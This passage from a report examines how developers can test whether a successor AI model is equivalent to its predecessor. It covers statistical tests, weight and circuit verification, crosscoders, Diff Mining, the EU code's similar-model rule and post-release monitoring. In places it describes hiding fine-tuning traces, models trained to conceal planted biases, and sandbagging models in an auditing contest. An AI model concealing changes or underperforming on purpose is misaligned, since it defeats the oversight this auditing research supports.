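The evidence for such traces is good for ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter a little. It is weaker for LoRA, a common method that uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the network. All the tests that Chauvin and colleagues compared had trouble detecting LoRA training. In a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA changed the parameters about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA changed them about as much as a single full step. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high to train two models with LoRA on 500 examples, and detected the change within the first pass through the examples. These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

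Someone could also remove the trace on purpose. While teaching B a new skill, they could penalise every departure from A's probabilities on ordinary prompts, so that B changes only when it uses the skill. The argument from traces therefore rules out accidental or careless training much better than it rules out deliberate concealment.

When B is openly a retrained version of A, it is a drawback that retraining changes the replies to every prompt, because the test rejects equivalence whether the training taught accounting or chemistry. The size of the change may be more informative. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning sooner when the training text was of the same kind as the test prompts. A developer could measure the distance between A and B separately for prompts about chemistry, law, programming and other subjects, and look for subjects where it is unexpectedly large. If B's extra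 training was on accounting software and its replies to chemistry questions have changed as much as its replies about accounting, its chemistry skills need testing directly. The developer still has to think to include chemistry, and a change confined to a few unusual prompts within a subject would hardly affect that subject's average.

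## Comparing weights, training and internal representations

Behavioural tests cannot find a difference that never shows in the replies. But a developer also has both models' parameters, usually called weights, and a record of how its engineers trained each model. For example, no prompt would reveal the spare block of parameters described earlier, but anyone who compared the two weight files would see it.

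However, comparing weights directly usually finds too many differences for the developer to tell which ones matter, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

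### Identical weights

If B's weights are identical to A's and the same software runs both, they are the same model. They have the same output distribution on every prompt and learn the same things from the same fine-tuning, so they have the same abilities. The developer can check in seconds whether the weights match by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file that in practice match only if the files do.

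Two products built on that model can still differ in what they can do, as GPT-6 Astra did in its two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. The software that runs the weights can also make a difference. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares versions of the same models in two widely used software libraries, Transformers and vLLM, which often carry out the same calculation in different steps. Its program, Emerge, first matches the inputs and weights of the two versions. Whenever both versions apply the same operation to matched numbers, it matches the results too. Where the operations differ but give the same numbers in a trial run, it proposes a rule that the two are interchangeable and checks the rule before using it. Emerge counts the versions as equivalent if the matches reach the final output.

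Emerge took 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and about six minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new ones, which the libraries' developers confirmed. One of the new bugs affected Qwen1, an early Alibaba model. vLLM left out an adjustment that the model needs once a prompt exceeds a certain length, so an evaluation suite of short questions would not have shown the bug.

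Emerge's result is not quite a proof, because it uses a solver to check simple rules for every possible value but tests complicated operations only on random inputs. Two of the three bugs it missed were in parts of the software that its inputs never reached. Emerge can handle billions of parameters because the weights are the same on both sides, and it never has to work out what the network does with them. This no longer works once the developer has retrained B.

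### Proving that two networks agree

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The region might be every image that differs only slightly from a given photo. The verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property is proved.

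*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their numerical outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a given region, and top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same category. Suppose network A scores a picture 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and network B scores it 0.49 and 0.51. With ε = 0.05, these scores are consistent with ε-equivalence but rule out top-1 equivalence.

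The most efficient proofs track the difference between the networks layer by layer. Suppose A multiplies its input by 2, B multiplies it by 2.1, and the input is between 0 and 1. A verifier that analyses each network separately finds that A's output is between 0 and 2 and B's is between 0 and 2.1, so it can only show that they differ by at most 2.1. A verifier that tracks the difference gets 0.1 times the input, which is at most 0.1. Teuber and colleagues' tool does this for networks with similar weights. On pruned networks (copies with some weights removed) that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence, so Teuber and colleagues proposed a weaker property, which requires agreement only where the first network is confident of its answer.

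The problem is hard in general. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once we know which ones are on, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula. But, as with neuron coverage, there are too many on-off patterns to check one by one, and a counterexample could be in any of them. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute exactly the same function is easy with one hidden layer, but coNP-complete with any fixed number of two or more hidden layers, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved the same for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence.

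*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives one reason why it is hard to decide whether two networks are equivalent. We can quickly turn any instance of a hard puzzle about graphs into a small network that gives a non-zero output for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to decide whether this network is equivalent to one that always gives zero would therefore also settle whether the puzzle has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and a particular pair of trained networks may be much easier to compare.

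Size is the other obstacle. Verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Llama-3 8B, which is small by current standards, has about 460,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone. Each one acts on every token, so a 100-token prompt involves about 46 million neuron outputs. The model also multiplies internal values together, which ReLU networks do not do.

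The work closest to language models covers very narrow tasks. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extracts circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, for closing a quotation mark and for choosing the right type of closing bracket. It uses a solver to check that they match over a limited set of inputs. Small circuits were repeatedly almost, but not fully, exact on inputs outside the data used to extract them. Three connections were enough for quotation marks, but an exact circuit for brackets had to keep all 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Proving that A and B agree on every prompt would be a far larger task.

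### Crosscoders

Researchers use model diffing to search for differences between models without specifying in advance what to look for. It does not prove that the models are equivalent. One tool is the crosscoder, which works like the sparse autoencoder described earlier but learns a single dictionary of features for two models, A and B. If a feature helps to reconstruct A's activity but not B's, it counts as exclusive to A.

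Training pushes a crosscoder towards features that serve both models, so it tends to overlook features that only one model has. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. To find out what a feature does, they steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

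One kind of difference was expected from earlier work. Qwen3-8B had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. By default, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the feature was turned up and gave a more truthful answer when it was turned down. A feature in GPT-OSS that controls copyright refusals was unexpected. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce, so the feature was not suppressing an ability to recite.

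The search was not fully repeatable. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, with different settings or random starting points. All five found the broad Communist Party feature and four found American exceptionalism, but only two or three found each of the narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a feature, five independent runs have about a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

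The crosscoder also raised many false alarms, as most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, reserving features found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because a person can check a false alarm, while a missed feature may go unnoticed.

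Even a real exclusive feature shows only that one model represents something differently from the other, so Llama may know as much about the Communist Party as Qwen does. The method also worked poorly in preliminary experiments that compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is the usual relationship between A and B.

### Asking another model to describe the difference

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler method in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to both models and had a third language model list the differences between each pair of replies. They grouped similar differences and turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "A gives more dangerous advice". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For comparison, they also ran the same replies through a model with a sparse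 autoencoder and searched for features that were active more often in one model's replies than in the other's. Neither method used the internals of the two models being compared, so the study does not show how well crosscoders would have done.

The two methods performed about equally well on two fine-tuned models with known changes. Both detected that the first, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice. The judge found harmful advice in only 3.4% of the new replies, or 17 prompts, but it came from the fine-tuned model every time. The simpler method also detected that this model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

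Both methods missed the change in the second model, a version of Google's Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the replies to these prompts. The methods instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The simple method also reported that the fine-tuned model got more facts wrong. This hypothesis was much less reliable, because when the judge saw a difference in factual accuracy, it was in the expected direction only 72% of the time.

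Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. These are changes in formatting rather than ability, but a developer might not think to test for them.

### Diff Mining

Fine-tuning may leave traces in the scores of tokens that a model almost never writes. Suppose a text begins "The weather today is", and model A gives "sunny" a score of 9 and "cake" a score of 1. Model B, a copy of model A fine-tuned on recipes, gives them 9 and 3. The odds of "cake" against "sunny" have risen from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 400. Someone reading a few replies would see no change, but the score of "cake" has risen more than that of any other token.

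In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for such gains directly. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, they subtract the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's and record the tokens with the largest increases. They then report the tokens recorded most often. They recommend recording 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The method needs both models' scores and a shared vocabulary, which a developer comparing A with its direct successor will usually have.

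The method was tested on a Llama 3.3 70B model in which other researchers had planted 52 biases. They had trained the model to act on false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, for example that they like recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to hide this. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one bias concerned. The results depended on the input text. With Spanish or multilingual texts, the method found colour words, which matched a bias about replies in Spanish. With school maths problems, it found tokens related to a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

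The paper matches 32 of the 48 top-ranked tokens to a planted bias or to the general subject of AI. Some of the other 16 may be false alarms, though the paper lists only some of the matches. Even a correct token can reveal little about the bias. For example, "sodium" and "copper" were among the top-ranked tokens because the model tends to add a chemical element's atomic number, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess from the words alone.

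In another experiment, the researchers mixed the fine-tuning examples with up to twice as much ordinary text to make the training harder to detect. Diff Mining beat an earlier method at every mixture. This is still a fairly easy test, because most of the text used to train a real successor might have nothing to do with the ability being investigated.

### Knowing how the developer made a compressed copy

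The developer's records can narrow down what could have changed. Suppose the developer makes B by storing A's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 and does nothing else. B gets no new training data, so all its skills must come from A. This is better evidence than any benchmark result that B has gained no new skill, and it supports OpenAI's rule that quantized models ordinarily need no additional safety measures. B may still have lost some of A's skills, so the developer has to test for that.

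Compression can also bring out an ability that A does not show. Suppose engineers stop A from giving dangerous instructions by moving one weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Rounding to one decimal place turns both numbers into 0.5, so compression erases the change. Real models have billions of weights and use finer rounding, but safety training that moves weights only slightly could be erased in the same way. B would then do more than A does by default, but no more than someone could elicit from A by undoing its safety training.

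Rounding changes each weight by a small known amount, which is a useful starting point for proving that a compressed copy behaves like the original. *SimCert* (2026) aims to certify the similarity of compressed networks with a stated probability. For a deep network, however, the guaranteed limit on the difference can grow quickly. If the verifier can show only that each layer at most doubles the difference, 32 layers could multiply it by about 4 billion. The real difference is probably far smaller, but the verifier can't assume that.

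### Knowing the data behind a small fine-tune

Anyone who read the French-speaking Qwen model's training data would have seen the trigger string immediately, because 150 of the 500 examples contained it. Reading is less reliable with a larger dataset. If those 150 examples were among a million ordinary ones, someone who read 1,000 at random would have only a 14% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 20,000 for a 95% chance. A program could search the whole dataset for strange strings, if the developer thought to look for them.

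Training records are also a poor guide to side effects. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, or to assume that users are women, could not confidently predict that it would also get more facts wrong. Kempf and colleagues saw signs of increased factual errors in both models. In the earlier experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, training on one behaviour also brought out another. Reinforcement learning makes the records even less informative. Engineers provide tasks and a way of scoring them, and the model learns from its own attempts, so there may be no list of examples that shows what it learned.

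Training records and diffing results can be checked against each other. If the records show that B's extra training was on accounting software, Diff Mining should bring up mostly accounting terms. Names of chemicals would be a reason to test B's knowledge of chemistry.

### When a comparison finds nothing

Once a method has found a difference, the developer can check it. A crosscoder feature may be a false alarm, but steering the model or writing a few new prompts will usually show whether it affects behaviour, however unreliable the crosscoder is. If a method finds nothing, the developer has nothing to check and can only rely on the method's ability to find differences that exist.

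Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used a crosscoder to compare Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further on people's preferences. They found no features exclusive to either model, yet users on Arena rated the further-trained version 20 points higher, or 15 points higher after adjusting for style. When Boughorbel and colleagues instead compared each version with the base model from which both came, they found 113 features exclusive to Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 exclusive to the further-trained version.

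The second comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Boughorbel and colleagues sorted these features into categories and reported that safety features became 32.8% more prominent. The published percentages match 18 of 112 features before the extra training and 19 of 89 after it, so the number of safety features barely changed while the total fell.

As with a two-sample test, the developer needs to know the detection rate. If Diff Mining finds about a third of hidden biases like the 52 planted ones, it would miss a model's only such bias about two times in three. Detection rates for real successors may be lower. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. They also describe a contest in which auditors had to judge which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. Two of the five were underperforming,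 and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

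## Claims of equivalence that the evidence can support

A search that finds no difference between models A and B supports a claim only about the kinds of difference it could have found. The developer can state those limits by replacing "B is equivalent to A" with "A and B are equal on suite S, within margin d, for prompts drawn from P, under elicitation budget E, as of date T."

### A claim with figures

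For A and B, such a claim might read:

> On 4,000 programming tasks, chosen at random from those that users gave A in September, the success rates of A and B differ by less than 2 percentage points. Each model had one attempt per task, with up to 10 million tokens, in whichever of two scaffolds suited it better. We checked this on 1 November.

The engineers would choose each model's scaffold on a separate set of tasks. Suppose A then solves 71.2% of the 4,000 tasks and B solves 71.9%, and exactly one of the two models solves the task in 20% of cases. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2/4,000) = 0.71 percentage points, so the 90% confidence interval for B's score minus A's runs from −0.5 to +1.9 points. The whole interval lies within 2 points of zero, so the developer can make the claim. At AISI's cost of about $10 for 50 million tokens, the 8,000 attempts would cost about $16,000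 if every attempt used its whole budget.

The developer should also say in advance what would make it withdraw the claim.

| Limit | Finding that would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|
| Suite (S) | B's training data contained some of the tasks, or the grader made errors that favoured one model |
| Margin (d) | A repeat on new tasks shows a gap of more than 2 points |
| Prompts (P) | Users now send a different mix of tasks |
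| Elicitation (E) | A new scaffold helps one model much more than the other within the same token limit |
| Date (T) | The developer has changed the software, tools or safeguards around B |

A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate a claim of equivalence even if neither model changes. Suppose B is 20 points worse than A on database tasks, which made up 1% of the September sample. This gap lowers B's average by 0.2 points. If database tasks grow to 15% of use, the same gap lowers it by 3 points, which is more than the margin.

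The claim can also remain true but stop being useful. If B breaks into a company's network when given 100 million tokens, that doesn't contradict a claim about 10 million tokens. But a developer who was using the claim to apply A's safety assessment to B can no longer do so. A developer who hasn't said what the claim is for could dismiss every unwelcome discovery as outside the claim's limits.

### The EU's rule for similar models

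Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025) sets a rule for claims of equivalence by developers who sign the voluntary code. The chapter covers what EU law calls systemic risks, and signatories must address four of them: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Developers apply the rule to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

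B may count as "similarly safe or safer" than A if it meets three criteria:

1. The developer foresees no materially different scenario in which B, but not A, leads to the harm in question.
2. B's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all no higher than A's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think that B is riskier.

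A must also qualify as a safe reference model. It must have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must know A well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

If B qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent external evaluators to test B for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to B after release, or publish a summary of its report on B. If B qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the update it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It still has to identify the risks itself and justify B's status to the AI Office.

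The chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but gives no figure. Some margin is needed, because if A and B are equally good, B has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than A on every one of ten independent benchmarks. A strict developer might want 95% confidence that B is no better than A. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, with scores near 70% and independent errors, B would then have to score about 3.4 points lower than A, and an equally good B would do so only one time in twenty. A lax developer might accept any gap that isn't statistically significant. The developer has to choose a margin between these extremes and defend it.

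It is also unclear whether B could later serve as the reference for a model C. It probably could not, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment and B skipped parts of it. The developer would then have to compare C with A. If B's shortened assessment instead counts as complete, small gains could add up from version to version.

### A latent ability under the rule

Suppose B finds a certain kind of serious flaw in network software in 8% of attempts, as o3 did in Heelan's test, and A does so in 0.1%, but the developer knows neither figure.

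B probably meets the criterion about risk scenarios. Cyberattacks are one of the four compulsory risks, so the developer has already described an attacker who uses A to find flaws in software. B makes that scenario more likely without adding a new one.

B probably meets the benchmark criterion too, because most lightweight benchmarks have no item that requires this skill. Even if one did, and the testers gave each model five attempts, there would be about a 66% chance that both models failed all five.

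Whether B meets the criterion about known differences depends on its training. If the developer trained B on examples of security flaws, it should expect a rise in risk and give up the exemption, but it would have no such warning if the extra training was on accounting software. The word "known" also gives developers a reason not to compare the models' internals, since they may find something that makes them lose the exemption. The chapter partly offsets this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

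The rule's best protection against latent abilities is in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that a model performs below its ability, whether because the testers did too little or because the model deceived them. These methods include more computation, better scaffolds and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Their elicitation must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds that developers expect the model to have in use.

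An attacker who makes 100 attempts with B is almost certain to find at least one flaw, but with A the chance is about 10%. Testers would see this difference if they made as many attempts on a suitable task. On a literal reading, the elicitation duty also applies to the benchmarks in Appendix 2, because they must follow the same part of the chapter as other model evaluations. But a benchmark with 100 attempts per item and a purpose-built scaffold is no longer very light.

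Developers can easily confuse these benchmarks with the "lighter-touch" evaluations that the chapter requires during a model's life, which don't have to meet the same standards. Suppose model A scored 40% on a hacking test in its full assessment, after months of elicitation, and model B scores 35% in a quick automated run. B might score 50% with the same elicitation, so its lower score doesn't show that it's safer. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly require the developer to test both models under the same conditions.

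Outsiders often can't check this from published reports. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from AI, compares developers' elicitation methods. Its entry for one developer lists special post-training, scaffolds and prompting, but notes that the developer's system card did not specify which evaluations used which technique.

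The rule can also carry a mistake over from A to B. If A has a dangerous latent ability that its assessment missed, B can have the same ability and be as safe as A, though neither model is safe. If users discover the ability in A a year later, A may lose its status as a safe reference model, and the developer then has six months to find another reference for B or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped for B. That is a long time to leave B's status open, because most of the users' discoveries described earlier took days or weeks. The chapter's other duties still apply in the meantime, and the developer must restrict or withdraw B if it decides that the risk is unacceptable.

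### Use and criticism of the rule

No developer appears to have said publicly that it relied on the rule for a particular model. This is weak evidence that none has, because the public might not see the justification. The developer would give it in a report that the AI Office would see, but B's status removes the duty to publish a summary of that report.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template, gives the clearest picture of how a developer might apply the rule. Its imaginary developer compares B with a reference model on the chapter's three criteria, runs lighter evaluations to confirm that B stays within established bounds, and reduces external evaluation and monitoring for the risks concerned. The developer still monitors B for unexpected abilities and revises its decision if new information emerges.

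Some criticism of the chapter's wider approach also applies to the rule. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that the code ties the depth of testing to the results of lighter tests. This saves effort when the light tests are sensitive, but a latent ability that they miss will not prompt a fuller test. Another difficulty concerns affordances, the code's term for what a model's circumstances allow it to do, such as use particular tools. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that these arise from the interaction between the model, its interface and its users. Two models with equal benchmark scores could therefore pose different risks if only one can send emails. The developer would have to catch this under the criterion about known differences.

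### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration has long used a similar rule for medical devices. For many devices, a manufacturer can skip the full approval process by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

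A device cleared in this way can be the predicate for the next one, so small differences can build up over decades. Some chains begin with devices that were on sale before the modern rules came in in 1976 and never had a full review. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the US market by this route without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 after many implants failed early. The EU chapter similarly accepts models from before July 2025 as references without a full assessment, but it probably doesn't allow long chains. Its six-month rule is also stricter, since a medical device generally keeps its clearance even if its predicate later turns out to be unsafe.

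The device test depends heavily on intended use, which limits the claim much as P does in the claim about A and B. A hip implant has one use, so the manufacturer knows what to test. People use a general-purpose language model for anything they can put into words, and the uses that worry regulators most are those the developer doesn't intend.

### What prompts developers to look again

Developers also need to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Their rules are mostly based on what goes into a model, its test results, or how much time has passed.

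METR's template includes rules of the first two kinds. The template's imaginary developer runs lighter evaluations each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training. It also runs them before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it, and when benchmarks show new abilities. It repeats the full assessment when it expects or finds a material change. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, a developer that counts from the last assessment would pass a doubling after two updates and the fourfold trigger Anthropic used earlier after four.

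A trigger based on compute is useful for latent abilities because it doesn't require anyone to notice them. But a small fine-tune like the French-speaking Qwen model's would not set it off, because it added almost nothing to the total compute. A rule triggered by every phase of post-training would have covered that fine-tune.

OpenAI's current framework relies more on judgement. Staff record why a model's risks are acceptable and, where they can foresee them, the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to listing in advance the reasons for withdrawing a claim. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. If the developer of A and B did the same, any serious doubt about whether B had gained a dangerous ability would count against the claim of equivalence.

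Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now built around Risk Reports, with provisions on their timing and on external review. Google's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 10% on whether third parties repeat the company's evaluations, because Google said only that it might bring in outside evaluators when it needed another opinion on how close a model was to a danger threshold.

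The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the leading companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A developer without a numerical threshold can decide after the fact that B's improvement was too small to matter.

### Why not reassess every version?

Lighter tests may miss dangerous differences between versions, which is the reason to assess every version fully. But if every difference required a full assessment, so would every bug fix. At the chapter's 20 business days or more per assessment, a developer who updates its model monthly would be testing nearly all the time. Delay can also do harm. If B corrects a fault that makes A give bad medical advice, people keep getting that advice from A while the developer tests B.

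Rules that are too burdensome may also have little effect in practice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a British institute that studies AI policy, preferred, on balance, that companies be honest about their constraints rather than keep commitments they won't follow.

OpenAI's framework offers a rough way to compare the costs, since the severe harms it covers include a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses. Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of preventing such an incident if B would otherwise cause one. The assessment is then worth its cost if B has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing the incident without it. Nobody knows that chance for a typical update, but it is surely lower for a change in formatting than for a month of training on hacking tasks, and it also depends on what people could already do with A.

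The distance from a danger threshold also matters. Suppose danger begins at about 60% on some test and A scores 10%. B could score 30% and still be well below the threshold, even if the testers had missed a good deal of its ability. The developer then only needs to show that B is far from 60%, not that it is equivalent to A. But if A scores 57%, B could be within 2 points of A and score 59%, which leaves very little room for error.

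One compromise is to fully assess some versions, chosen at random. If the developer assesses a quarter of its versions, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four successive versions is chosen. The developer can't predict which, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. Random checks would also show how often the lighter tests miss something, which a developer can't learn from the lighter tests alone.

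### Monitoring after release

The claim about A and B describes the models on one date. To keep relying on it, the developer has to watch for findings that would require withdrawing it. Methods suggested in the European Commission chapter include collecting user feedback, paying people who report faults, watching public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse, and supporting outside researchers.

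The developer must update its report if there is good reason to believe that the case for accepting B's risks has been seriously weakened. Examples include a material change in B's abilities through further training, new tools or more computation per answer, and a serious incident involving B or a similar model, possibly A. A large improvement in evaluation methods is another example. A much better way of eliciting abilities could therefore require an update even if B itself hasn't changed.

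Monitoring can catch behaviour that is too rare for tests to find. If B does something dangerous once in a million replies and gives 10 million replies a day, it will do so about ten times a day, but those ten replies are hard to find. Suppose an automatic filter detects half of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 10,000 replies a day, only five of them dangerous. Staff who review 200 flagged replies a day will find a dangerous one about every ten days.

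A developer who claims that a behaviour is rare can decide in advance how many cases in real use would lead it to withdraw the claim, which makes it harder to explain the cases away. Suppose B gave 30,000 replies in testing without showing the behaviour, and the developer claimed that its rate was at most 1 in 10,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 replies from real use would contain five or more cases less than 1% of the time, so the developer should withdraw the claim if it finds five.

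Monitoring can also miss dangerous abilities. Privacy rules can limit which conversations staff may read, as they did at Anthropic. Someone planning an attack can split the work into requests that each look innocent. If nobody has yet tried a task that uses the ability, there is nothing to detect. Outside evaluators could test for such abilities directly, but the developer doesn't have to give them access to a model with similarly safe status. B can therefore go without independent testing for a risk both before and after its release.

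A developer who runs B on its own servers can restrict it or bring back A if a claim of equivalence turns out to be wrong. Once the developer publishes B's parameters, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded, and they can fine-tune those copies however they like. The elicitation budget for a safety claim about a published model therefore has to cover whatever people may do with the copies for as long as they are in use.
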